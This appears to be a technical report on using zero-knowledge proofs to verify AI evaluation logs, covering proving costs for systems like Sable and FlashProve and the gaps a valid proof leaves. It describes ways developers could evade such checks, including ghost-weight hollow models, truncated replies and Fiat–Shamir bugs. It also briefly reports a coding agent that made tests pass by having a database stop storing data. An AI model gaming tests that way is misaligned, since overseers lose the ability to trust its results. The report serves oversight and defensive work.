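Solberg's main test used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers. If M-1 had the same design, a single pass over 1,023 positions would cover run 4,217, with one position for each of the 724 prompt tokens and each reply token except the last. At each position, a layer receives a list of 5,120 numbers.

| Step | What the model computes | How the proof covers it |
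|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Scales each list to a standard size | Sumcheck for the sum of squares, table for the inverse square root |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies each list by three weight matrices | Sumcheck, ending in a claim about the weights |
| Position | Rotates queries and keys according to their place in the text | Multiplication by public constants, table for rounding |
| Scores | Compares each query with the keys up to its own position | Sumcheck |
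| Softmax | Turns the scores into proportions | Tables of exponentials and reciprocals |
| Mixing | Averages the values in these proportions, then multiplies by a fourth matrix | Two sumchecks, table for rounding |
| Feed-forward network | Multiplies by two more matrices, applies a curve called SiLU and multiplies by a seventh matrix | Sumchecks, table for SiLU |

The model normalises the list again before passing it to the feed-forward network. It adds the results of the mixing step and the network to the list it started with.

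The developer goes through the model twice. On the first pass, it computes each layer, commits to the values and keeps only the layer's input. After the last layer, it hashes the commitments to get the random numbers for the lookups. On the second pass, it works backwards through the layers, recomputing each one and proving it starting with that layer's last step.

A claim about the layer's output leads to claims about the feed-forward matrices, then the mixing step, and so on up the table. The last claim is about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the developer repeats the process for that layer. At the first layer, the remaining claim is about the committed weights that turn each token into a list of numbers, and the regulator knows which tokens were in the prompt. Separate constraints show that the final scores and the seed produce exactly the tokens in the reply.

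Attention, which covers the scores, softmax and mixing, compares each position with every earlier one. This makes about 524,000 pairs, and each layer does the comparison 40 times in parallel, producing 21 million scores per layer. Each score needs a committed value and a table lookup.

The proof also applies only to a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Floating-point rounding can vary between runs, so Solberg had to define an integer version and fix every rounding step. The integer version's most likely next token matched the original model's in 86% of positions. If a developer proves its test results with an integer version of M-1, the build identity should name that version, and the developer should provide the same version to customers.

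### Why proving costs more than running

Making a proof takes tens to thousands of times as long as running the model. Xia and colleagues give four main reasons.

AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Field elements have 31 to 64 bits in newer systems and about 256 bits in systems based on elliptic curves, so one field multiplication can take many chip multiplications. Most provers also don't use the chip's fastest circuits, because those only handle low-precision numbers.

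A model answering a question can discard each intermediate value after using it, but a prover has to account for all of them. For 16,384 tokens, Solberg's proof covers about 600 billion committed numbers. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, more than 70 times the size of the model's 8-bit weights.

The producer must also encode and hash everything it commits to. Xia and colleagues cite a test in which a powerful server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a single list of 268 million numbers and prove it. The producer can reuse its existing commitment to the weights but must open it in each proof. In Xia and colleagues' measurements of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), opening the commitment took about 11.5 seconds for a model with seven billion parameters, whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. A developer could therefore save time by proving several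 of its 10,000 short runs together.

If this data doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, the producer must move it in and out or recompute it, as Solberg does. In the cases Xia and colleagues could measure, moving data took at most 8% of the time. Running out of memory was the bigger problem. One fine-tuning proof was too large for a 40 GB GPU but finished on an 80 GB one.

The slowest step varied between systems. In one, it was opening commitments when inputs were short and recomputing the model's values when they were longer. In another, sumchecks took more than 80% of the time. A chip that speeds up one of these operations may therefore help one prover a lot and another hardly at all.

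### Proving the grader and the harness

The provers described so far handle the limited set of operations that a neural network uses, so their designers can optimise each one. *zkGPT*, for example, fuses constraints so that non-linear layers take less computation to prove. The grader and the harness are ordinary programs, with loops, text comparisons and branches. A developer can use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) for these programs.

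A zkVM imitates a simple processor. The developer compiles the grader for that processor and runs it, and the zkVM records every instruction. The proof shows that each step follows from the one before and that every read from memory returns the last value written there. The claim being proved includes the program's digest, so a regulator that has rebuilt the grader from source can compare digests to confirm which code ran.

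A zkVM's generality makes it a poor choice for proving the model's computation. A pass over 1,023 tokens with 32 billion weights takes about 33 trillion multiplications, and a zkVM would have to account for several instructions for each. With sumcheck, the prover can prove a whole matrix product without committing to the individual multiplications. But a grader that searches a 300-token reply for a few dozen phrases might need fewer than a million instructions.

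For run 4,217, the developer could make two proofs. One shows that the committed weights produced the reply from the prompt. The other shows that the grader with digest 58f1…, given the reply with digest c07a…, returned "pass". The regulator hashes the reply to confirm that both proofs refer to the same text.

The developer can run parts of the harness, such as the code that assembles the prompt, through the zkVM in the same way. Most zkVMs run compiled languages such as Rust, so the developer would have to either rewrite a Python harness or prove the Python interpreter's work as well. If the grader is a language model, it needs a neural-network prover and a commitment to its own weights.

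## What proving a language model's run costs

Nearly all the computation needed to prove run 4,217 comes from the model, because the grader takes so few steps by comparison. Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024 it took minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. By November 2026 a single chip could prove about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion parameters. A developer could now afford to prove a log of 10,000 runs, but the cost depends heavily on how much of each reply a proof checks.

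### Progress since 2024

The 2024 system zkLLM used sumcheck for the matrix products, lookup tables for most other steps and a special method for attention. In 2025, zkGPT proved runs of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, without a GPU.

Several companies now work on the problem. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lagrange that proves a model's whole computation, from the input tokens to the choice of the next token. According to the project's code repository, also called *DeepProve*, the system works with GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2.

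The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding and said it had solved a problem people considered impossible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company's system handles up to 16,000 tokens, and that the company calls its benchmarks, run on one H100 GPU, alpha results.

The table gives some published proving times.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
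|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU only | About 22 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | About 221 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |

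These figures are not directly comparable, because the models, chips and lengths of text all differ. Solberg calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token. Some of that gain presumably comes from a newer GPU, and unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't hide the weights.

Developers also measure the overhead against different baselines. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but Solberg's baseline is Sable's own integer version of the model, not ordinary serving software. FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, measured against vLLM, which companies use to serve models. For general-purpose proofs, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues still gave 1,000 times the original computation or more as typical in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026).

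### How FlashProve works

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from several universities and companies, and tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds of GPU time for 1,000 tokens with a full batch.

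The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. A user downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once and can then check any number of proofs against it. The provider has to make a new commitment after 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

FlashProve makes the proofs after the model has replied. The prover has the finished text, so it can process all the positions together. Waiting also lets the provider collect requests and prove them in batches when it has spare GPUs.

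Maverick's 400 billion weights don't fit on one GPU. Even at four bits each, they take up 200 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. FlashProve therefore keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and moves them to the GPU about one layer at a time. It needs about 290 GB of main memory, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

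Requests in the same batch can share these transfers, which probably explains much of the difference between the speeds that Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports:

| Requests in a batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 59 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111 | 3.7 minutes | 9.2 seconds |
| 64 | 123 | 8.9 minutes | 8.3 seconds |

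Batches of 64 are unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory. A user who wants a proof within a minute therefore pays for about six times as much GPU time as one who can wait for a batch of 24.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters, or 4%. The computation FlashProve needs grows with the number of these active parameters. If each token used all 400 billion, a proof could take more than twenty times as long.

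Other provers don't necessarily save as much on such models. Solberg also tested Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token. The proof for 4,096 tokens took 85 seconds, compared with 122 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters. Using a tenth of the parameters saved only 30% of the time. Per active parameter, Sable's proofs of this smaller model took 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve's proofs of Maverick.

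**Checking a proof.** A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. The monitor needs no GPU to check it and never handles the weights. The check takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so extra threads hardly speed up a single check. For a monitor with many proofs, giving each thread its own proof works better.

### How much of a reply one proof checks

By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. It shows that the committed model would give that token the highest probability of coming next after the given text. If the developer supplies one such proof for run 4,217, the regulator learns that M-1 would have written the last token of the reply after the other 1,023, but learns nothing about who wrote those. The proof would still be valid if the developer had written a refusal by hand and let M-1 add only the full stop.

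FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. Solberg describes this test as looser than requiring the most likely token each time, so the developer may have some freedom to choose between tokens that are almost equally likely under the model, much as with a statistical comparison.

A looser test may be hard to avoid if the provider serves the model in the normal way. FlashProve proves an integer version of Maverick, and on two sets of Wikipedia text this version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. At those rates, a genuine 300-token reply from the 16-bit model would contain 20 to 28 tokens that failed the strict test. The actual number would probably be lower, because models tend to assign a higher probability to their top token in text they generated themselves. The developer could avoid the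 problem by testing and releasing the integer version.

Neither setting covers random sampling, which the example evaluation uses because its temperature is one. To use FlashProve, the developer would have to rerun the evaluation at temperature zero, where the model always outputs the most likely next token.

That change weakens the evaluation. Suppose M-1 gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 5% of the time at temperature one. At temperature zero it will probably refuse every time, so the log won't show the problem. Customers who use the model at temperature one will still sometimes get the dangerous answer.

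Sable does cover sampling, but its integer model can't produce any token less than about one eight-thousandth as likely as the most likely one, because rounding reduces that token's chance to zero. This would matter only in a search for extremely rare behaviour.

### The cost of proving 10,000 runs

Suppose M-1 is a model like Maverick and the developer runs the evaluation at temperature zero. Each run has 1,024 tokens, the most that FlashProve can handle, so a slightly longer search result would make the run too long for FlashProve.

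With the optional setting, the developer needs one proof for each run. Proving the log's 10.24 million tokens at 111 tokens a second takes about 26 hours on one H100. With the default setting, the developer needs a separate proof for each of the 300 tokens in each reply, or three million proofs in all. The table compares the cost of both settings with that of proving a random sample of 300 runs, assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour.

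| | One proof per run | One proof per reply token | One proof for each of 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 10,000 | 3 million | 300 |
| H100 time | 26 hours | 7,700 hours | 46 minutes |
| Cost of the H100 | $77 | $23,000 | $2.30 |
| Size of the proofs | 188 GB | 56 TB | 5.6 GB |
| Checking on one thread | 58 hours | 2 years | 1.75 hours |
| Checking on 24 threads, one proof on each | 2.4 hours | 30 days | 5 minutes |

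Checking the 10,000 proofs takes 2.4 hours if the monitor has enough memory to check 24 at once. Using all 24 threads on one proof at a time would take 47 hours.

The first and third columns are probably a little too low, because FlashProve's published speed appears to be for the default setting, where the proof covers the choice of one token. With the optional setting, the proof must cover the model's scores for every possible next token at 300 positions. The middle column may be up to 15% too high, because the proofs for early tokens involve less text.

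With Sable, the developer could keep the temperature at one if M-1's weights are public. Sable can prove several sequences together if they have the same length, and four sequences of 4,096 tokens take 253 seconds. Sixteen runs of 1,024 tokens contain the same amount of text and should take no longer, since attention takes less computation on shorter sequences. If M-1 were the size of Qwen2.5-32B, the whole log would take 625 proofs and about 44 hours on one GPU. Solberg prices a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At the same hourly GPU rate, the log would cost about $110.

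Sable's proofs are larger than FlashProve's, at 106 to 477 MiB each, but there would be far fewer of them. Together they would take up 70 to 310 GB, and one processor core could check them all in three to ten hours.

Even the cheapest of these options costs much more than re-running the model. At FlashProve's ratio of 72 to one, serving all 10,000 runs takes about 21 minutes of H100 time. If the weights are public, or the developer trusts an auditor with them, the auditor can repeat the whole evaluation, including sampling, for about a dollar. A zero-knowledge proof is worth paying for mainly when nobody but the developer may hold the weights and the monitor doesn't trust the developer's hardware.

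### Proving only part of the work

Proving the sample of 300 runs in the last column gives the same chance of finding a false record as re-running that sample, provided a proof would expose the false record. FlashProve suits this because it can prove a request long after the model answered it.

The regulator could save more by using the default setting and picking one random token from each of the 300 replies. This should work fairly well against a developer that used a different model throughout, because many tokens would fail the test. It works badly against small edits. If the developer changed one word of a reply, the regulator would catch it only by picking that token, and the chance of that is about one in 300.

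*FlashProve-Next*, a separate project by an independent researcher, samples within each run. It criticizes existing systems for proving runs of an integer version of a model instead of the version providers serve. When the two versions give different outputs, an honest provider can't produce a proof.

In this design, the provider serves the model as usual, in floating-point arithmetic, and records intermediate values. It commits to these values after the reply. A hash or an outside seed then selects random blocks of the computation, favoring those that take more computation. For each selected block, the provider proves that the output follows from the recorded input, within a tolerance for rounding. Errors don't build up from layer to layer, because every check starts from recorded values. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix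 multiplication.

The main drawback is that the default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. These settings may be good enough for a customer who only wants to know whether the provider used a cheaper model, since a different model would make nearly every block wrong. They are no use for a safety log, because replacing 149 of 300 tokens could turn any answer into a refusal.

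Stricter limits require more proving. The default takes 315 samples, 105 from each of three groups. If half of a group is bad, the chance that all 105 samples miss the bad part is 2^−105, so even a provider that makes 2^64 attempts would almost certainly fail. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much proving. Even with the lower limit, the provider could replace 29 tokens in a 300-token reply.

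The prototype is also slow. On an RTX 6000D GPU, one proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether this version of the prover meets the formal definition of zero knowledge.

### Opening random paths

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the cryptography. Their method takes milliseconds where a full proof takes minutes, but gives a weaker guarantee.

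A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values of the neurons that feed into it by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. The producer commits to the values of all the neurons in a Merkle tree. The monitor then picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the producer opens its value and the values that feed into it. The monitor recomputes the neuron's value from those inputs and the committed weights, then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check until it reaches the network's input.

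For example, take a network with inputs 1 and 2 and two neurons in the middle:

- *A* = 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5
- *B* = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4
- output = 2 × *A* − *B* = 6

Suppose the producer claims that the output is 9. If it reports *A* and *B* correctly, the first check fails, because 2 × 5 − 4 isn't 9. It can pass that check by claiming that *A* was 6.5. The monitor then picks *A* or *B* at random for the next check. It finds the error if it picks *A*, because 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 isn't 6.5, but it finds nothing wrong if it picks *B*.

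The producer can move the false value back towards the input but can't get rid of it, because the monitor knows the input. The monitor therefore follows a path. Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking single neurons anywhere in the network, but this often missed a false output because the discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers.

In this small network, the monitor catches the producer half the time. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and if the producer could confine a false value to one of them, nearly every path would miss it. The method's security therefore depends on the assumption that two models with substantially different outputs also differ in many of their internal values.

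The experiments support this for an image classifier, ResNet-18, and for Llama-2-7B. When two models behaved very differently, the test always distinguished them. The researchers also tried to forge internal values with several methods, including one that gradually adjusts the values to fit the false output, but none escaped detection. They conjecture that forging is hard in general but haven't proved it, and a determined producer may find a better method.

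The method is best at catching a producer that swaps in a very different model. It may be enough against a covert adversary, since the monitor can test many replies and needs to catch the producer only once. It gives much less assurance that the producer hasn't changed a few words in a given reply. The method also isn't zero-knowledge. The monitor sees the real weights and values along each path, so a developer with secret weights couldn't use it in its current form.

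### Proofs of training

A developer may also want to prove how it trained a model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that rules for advanced AI increasingly depend on how much computation was used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators currently have to rely on what developers report.

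Training consists of many steps. In each one, the developer runs the model on a batch of text, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights. This takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on the same text. A proof of training has to cover all of this arithmetic and show that each step started from the weights the previous step produced.

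The available measurements are for fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues measured 11.5 seconds for one opening of the commitment to the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model. If every step needs one opening, a run of 1,000 steps would take over three hours for the openings alone.

Another problem in full training is that the weights change at every step, so the developer needs a new commitment each time. FlashProve's commitment can serve millions of requests because the weights stay the same between them. At 39 minutes each, the commitments for a training run of 100,000 steps would take more than seven years on one machine. Fine-tuning is easier if the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra ones, as many do.

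The computation itself would also be too expensive to prove in full. If proofs of training had the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve, a training run with $100 million of computation would cost $7.2 billion to prove. A developer would have to prove a random sample of steps instead, which could confirm roughly how much computation the run had used. But a sample could easily miss a few steps in which someone trained a backdoor into the model.

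Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible. Nobody has tested their proposed design on a full-scale training run.

### Whether providers offer these proofs

No major AI provider appears to sell proofs with its replies. Anthropic published FlashProve as research and called it "intermediate progress". Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab. Lagrange promotes DeepProve as a framework for others to build on, and Attestable's published results are still at the alpha stage.

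Developers can already get the software for such proofs free of charge. Anthropic has released FlashProve's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Solberg has released Sable's under the MIT licence.

A large service would need far more GPUs to prove all its replies than to generate them. A provider with a million 1,024-token requests a day could serve them with one or two H100s, but would need about 107 to prove them all with FlashProve. The proofs would take up nearly 19 TB a day, and the provider would need a new commitment about every 16 days. Running the model in the H100's confidential mode adds less than 7% overhead in most cases, so it is far easier to persuade providers to adopt hardware attestation.

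A provider could keep costs down by signing a receipt for every reply and proving only the few that a customer or regulator asks about. Each proof would take nine seconds of GPU time, which would cost the provider less than a cent.

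## What a valid proof leaves unproved

Suppose the developer pays to prove all 10,000 runs and the regulator's software accepts every proof. The regulator might conclude that the logged runs happened as recorded. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The statement the developer proved is the one the regulator cares about.
2. The commitment is to the right model.
3. The proof system is sound.
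4. The software implements that system correctly.
5. The computation in the proof is the one that produced the reply the user received.

A proof can pass the regulator's check even if one of these premises is false, so the regulator has to test them in other ways.

### What the developer proved

A proof may cover much less than a whole reply, as FlashProve's proofs do by default. Solberg also notes that FlashProve, unlike Sable, accepts a truncated reply as if it were complete. Suppose M-1 responds to a dangerous request with "I shouldn't help with this" and then helps anyway. The developer could log only that first sentence, and the proof would be valid even with the optional setting that checks every token. The regulator could make this much harder by accepting a reply only if it reaches the 300-token limit or ends with the model's own end marker, and requiring the proof to cover that marker.

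Proofs that allow for rounding errors leave other gaps. *FlashProve-Next* lists several kinds of cheating that its checks don't prevent. For example, a provider could ignore the parts of a long text that matter least to the next token. In a test on Qwen3-4B with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, this could have saved up to 34–55% of the computation while changing the results no more than ordinary rounding does.

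A provider could also blank out most of the model's internal record of the earlier text. In a model with 80 layers, doing this above the sixth layer would save about 92% of the computation for that text, but the checks might count only 4% of the work as bad, against a default limit of 50%. Nobody has measured how this would affect the replies. *FlashProve-Next* treats it as an exotic cheat because its only use is to fool this particular system. That may be reasonable for a customer worried about cheap substitutes, but a regulator facing a determined developer can't rule it out.

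### A large model that does a small model's work

When the weights are secret, the regulator sees only a commitment and a public description of the architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can fill a large architecture with weights that behave exactly like a much smaller model. The extra weights, called ghost weights, satisfy every equation in the proof but never change the result. The provider can answer users with the small model and, when asked for a proof, produce a valid one for the large model.

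The test used zkGPT on a desktop computer, with prompts of 64 tokens. The small model had six layers, each 512 numbers wide, and the provider declared 12 layers with a width of 1,024. The times in the table are multiples of the small model's times.

| | Small model | Small model declared as large | Real large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the prompt | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Time to write each token | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
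| Time to make a proof | 1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Size of the proof | 46 KB | 88 KB | 88 KB |

The provider took 58% less time to read prompts and 68% less time to write tokens than if it had honestly run a model of the declared size. Both models were tiny by current standards, but Gong and colleagues expect the method to work on larger ones because its algebra doesn't depend on the model's size.

The attack doesn't break the proof system, because the output does follow from the committed weights. A proof isn't evidence of how much work the provider did to answer the user, but people seem to misunderstand this. Gong and colleagues quote glossaries from two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, that present such proofs as confirming details like a model's size.

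No simple remedy exists. The provider could prove more facts about its weights, such as that certain matrices aren't all zero, but this would take a lot of computation, and a provider might design ghost weights that pass. Auditors could give the model unusually hard prompts, or switch off parts of it to see whether its replies change. Gong and colleagues think such tests would make cheating riskier without ruling it out. The provider could also run the model in a TEE, but the monitor would then have to trust the hardware again.

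The attack matters little for the example evaluation. If the developer releases M-1 under the commitment it used for the 10,000 runs, the regulator has tested the weights that customers will use. A hollow model passes or fails on its own behaviour, whatever size the developer declares. The developer also saves nothing on a run it proves, because the proof takes as much computation as one for a real large model. Giving customers a model with a different commitment would be a bigger problem. To detect this, the regulator has to ask for proofs of ordinary replies after the release.

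The conference reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers had much reason to exaggerate a model's size. Many users care more about quality than size, a large exaggeration might be noticeable, and a small one might save little. A treaty could create a stronger motive. According to Razzaq, one use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is to support rules on the pace of AI development by letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. Suppose inspectors used the declared size of a data centre's model to estimate how busy its chips were, and asked for proofs of only a few replies. A hollow model would then free some of the chips for secret training.

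### When a false claim passes

Solberg puts the chance that a false claim passes at 2^−103, assuming that the hash function behaves like a source of truly random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir method also requires the software to hash the whole claim and every message, and programmers have often got this wrong.

In the earlier sumcheck example, the true total was 70, and the producer had to send the polynomial 17 + 28*x* + 8*x*² before it learned that the random value was *x* = 3. If a programmer forgets to include the polynomial in the hash, the producer can compute *x* = 3 first and choose a polynomial to suit it. To claim a total of 71, it sends 14 + 38*x* + 5*x*². The values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 57, which add up to 71. The value at 3 is 173, the same as for the true polynomial. The producer can therefore complete the other steps honestly, and the monitor accepts the false total.

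In 2023, Quang Dao and colleagues searched open-source software for mistakes of this type and found 36 faulty implementations across 12 proof systems. One of the mistakes could have let an attacker create unlimited currency on a private smart-contract platform. In April 2025, developers of the Solana blockchain fixed a similar omission that could have let an attacker create unlimited amounts of certain tokens. The developers knew of no one having exploited it.

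Even hashing everything doesn't always make a proof system secure. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a widely studied proof system based on GKR. For any hash function, they could build a program for which the system would accept a proof of a false output. The program computes the same hash function, which lets its designer predict the proof system's supposedly random numbers. The attack needs a specially designed program, so a regulator is safer if it chooses the grader itself or at least reads the grader's source code.

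### What formal verification covered in SP1

Developers can reduce these risks with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program or protocol meets a precise specification. Many use Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

In October 2025, Succinct and Nethermind announced that they had verified the "entire core" of SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM that a developer could use to prove that its grader ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found that the Lean proofs cover 62 processor instructions, one step at a time. They show that if SP1's equations hold for a step, the step matches the official specification of RISC-V, the type of processor that SP1 imitates.

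A monitor needs to check the whole run, but the Lean proofs don't show that its steps fit together correctly or that each memory read returns the last value written to that address. Succinct and Nethermind listed both properties as assumptions. The proofs also assume that an optional memory-protection feature is off. When it is on, the equations Gunton describes no longer require each instruction to come from the loaded program, so a regulator relying on the verification would need to confirm that the feature was off.

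The standard RISC-V tests later exposed an error that the Lean proofs had missed. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests. One of the failed tests was for an instruction that SP1 has never supported. The other was for JALR, which adds two numbers to get an address, sets its last bit to zero and jumps there. SP1 didn't set the last bit to zero, and then rejected any address that wasn't a multiple of four. The Lean theorem for JALR didn't reveal the mistake because it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four.

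This error could stop an honest developer from proving a correct run, but it doesn't seem to let a false run pass. Compilers also rarely produce the addresses that trigger it. Still, readers of the announcement had little reason to expect SP1 to fail a standard test. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think writing the model and specification has become the hard part now that AI can do much of the proving.

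### FlashProve's two verifiers

According to Pogorelec, FlashProve's proofs can be checked with a fast C++ verifier meant for everyday use or a slow Lean verifier meant for reference. The Lean proofs establish that the slow verifier accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but the C++ verifier could still be wrong about other proofs. A regulator could use the C++ verifier for most of the 10,000 proofs and run the Lean verifier on a random sample and any disputed proof.

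Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper. The prover has no formal proof, but mistakes in it mainly put the developer at risk, because a faulty prover might fail to prove a true claim or leak information about the weights. A false claim can pass only if there is a mistake in the protocol or the verifier.

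Formalising a protocol can expose errors that human readers overlook. Dalal reports that Lean revealed such an error in a protocol described in 30 pages of dense mathematics. The protocol was supposed to hide its secrets perfectly but fell slightly short. The difference is probably harmless in practice, but a similar error in a soundness proof might not be.

Claude wrote the Lean proofs in Dalal's project, and people reviewed the statements it was proving. This division of labour is sensible because Lean rejects incorrect proofs but can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Lean can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug, a flaw that could let Lean accept a false theorem, and recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

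Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a way to connect a proof more closely to the working code. Their tools translate Rust programs into Lean, so the proof is about the translated program rather than a separate description of it. They have used this on parts of Plonky3, a library for building proof systems. The regulator would still have to trust the translation, but that is easier than comparing a whole program with a paper by hand.

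### The reply the user received

A developer may generate proofs for the integer version of a model but serve the floating-point one. Solberg says anyone who uses Sable should report the integer version's accuracy. On MMLU and the school maths problems in GSM8K, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. This suggests that the two versions have similar abilities, even though they often choose different tokens.

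These benchmarks don't measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. If customers use the floating-point version of M-1, the regulator should test both versions on the same prompts and compare their refusal rates, because the proof covers only the integer version's replies.

FlashProve's 1,024-token limit causes a similar problem, because many conversations are much longer. The developer could prove what M-1 would write given only the last 1,024 tokens of a conversation. But without the earlier text, that reply might differ from the one the user received.

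Even if the versions and the text match, a proof made afterwards doesn't show what the user saw. *FlashProve-Next* defines its claim as proof that someone has a valid record of the computation, not proof of which chip did the work. Suppose a user asks a question on Monday and gets a harmful answer from a cheaper model. On Tuesday the developer runs M-1 on the same question, gets a refusal, and logs it with Monday's date. The developer can produce a valid proof for the refusal because M-1 did generate it from that question.

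A signed receipt with each reply would make this harder, because the user could show that Monday's answer was different. The regulator could then ask the developer to prove the reply in the receipt. An evaluation has no users to supply receipts, so the regulator must rely on witnessed checkpoints and fresh random values to limit when the runs could have happened.

A valid proof also doesn't show that M-1 drafted the reply's tokens. Many services save time by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *FlashProve-Next* treats this as legitimate if every token in the final reply follows the committed sampling rule. If the check allows some tokens that break the rule, the small model can influence the reply's content.

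### A correct "pass" from a bad test

A valid proof shows that a computation ran as claimed, but not that its answer is true. If M-1 writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the developer can prove that M-1 wrote it. A proof of the score has the same limit. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by making it stop storing data. The database passed its tests, and a zero-knowledge proof that the tests had run correctly would have been valid.

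In the example, the developer might use a grader that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". A reply that begins with this phrase and then gives dangerous instructions would pass. The developer could then give the regulator a valid zkVM proof that the pinned grader returned "pass" for that reply, even though the score is misleading.

Suppose M-1 gives 500 dangerous replies and the grader misses a fifth of them. The log then shows 400 failures, or 4% instead of 5%. Proving all 10,000 scores would still confirm the 400 failures, because that is what the grader computed. The regulator can look for the other 100 by having people read some of the 9,600 replies that passed. A random sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, though the readers would still have to recognise it as dangerous.

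## Agent runs: checking tool results and other outside inputs

Even a valid proof of M-1's reply doesn't verify the search result that the model was given. Run 4,217 used one search, but an AI agent, a system that calls tools and acts on their answers, may use dozens in one run. The record of such a run mixes model steps, harness code and answers from companies the developer doesn't control.

A monitor can repeat the model steps and the harness code, but repeating a web search is not a useful check, because the search company keeps updating its index and may return a different page an hour later. The company is also unlikely to let the monitor run its software. And the monitor shouldn't repeat tool calls that have real effects, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

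### Run 4,217 as a chain

Suppose M-1 wrote the search query itself. The harness can record the run as a hash chain:

```
s0 = H(build identity, user's prompt, seed)
s1 = H(s0, search query)       M-1
s2 = H(s1, web request)        harness
s3 = H(s2, search result)      search company
s4 = H(s3, full prompt)        harness
s5 = H(s4, reply)              M-1
s6 = H(s5, score)              grader
```

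The developer puts s6 in the witnessed log, so it can't change any step afterwards. But it could have invented the search result before computing s3, so each link needs its own evidence.

| Link | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-run | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-1 writes the query and the reply | Yes, with a neural-network prover | Yes, with the weights, seed and batch sizes | Shows only who vouches for the text |
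| Harness builds the request and the prompt, grader scores the reply | Yes, with a zkVM | Yes | Shows only who vouches for the result |
| Search company returns the page | No | No | Yes, from the company or an independent witness |

The monitor must also check that the links fit together. The page the search company sent must be the one in the prompt, and that prompt must be the input in the proof of the reply. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a check is sound for the whole run if the evidence for every link is sound. The run is protected only against attackers that every link can resist. For example, a developer who can fake the search result can fake that part of the run even if the proof of the reply is sound.

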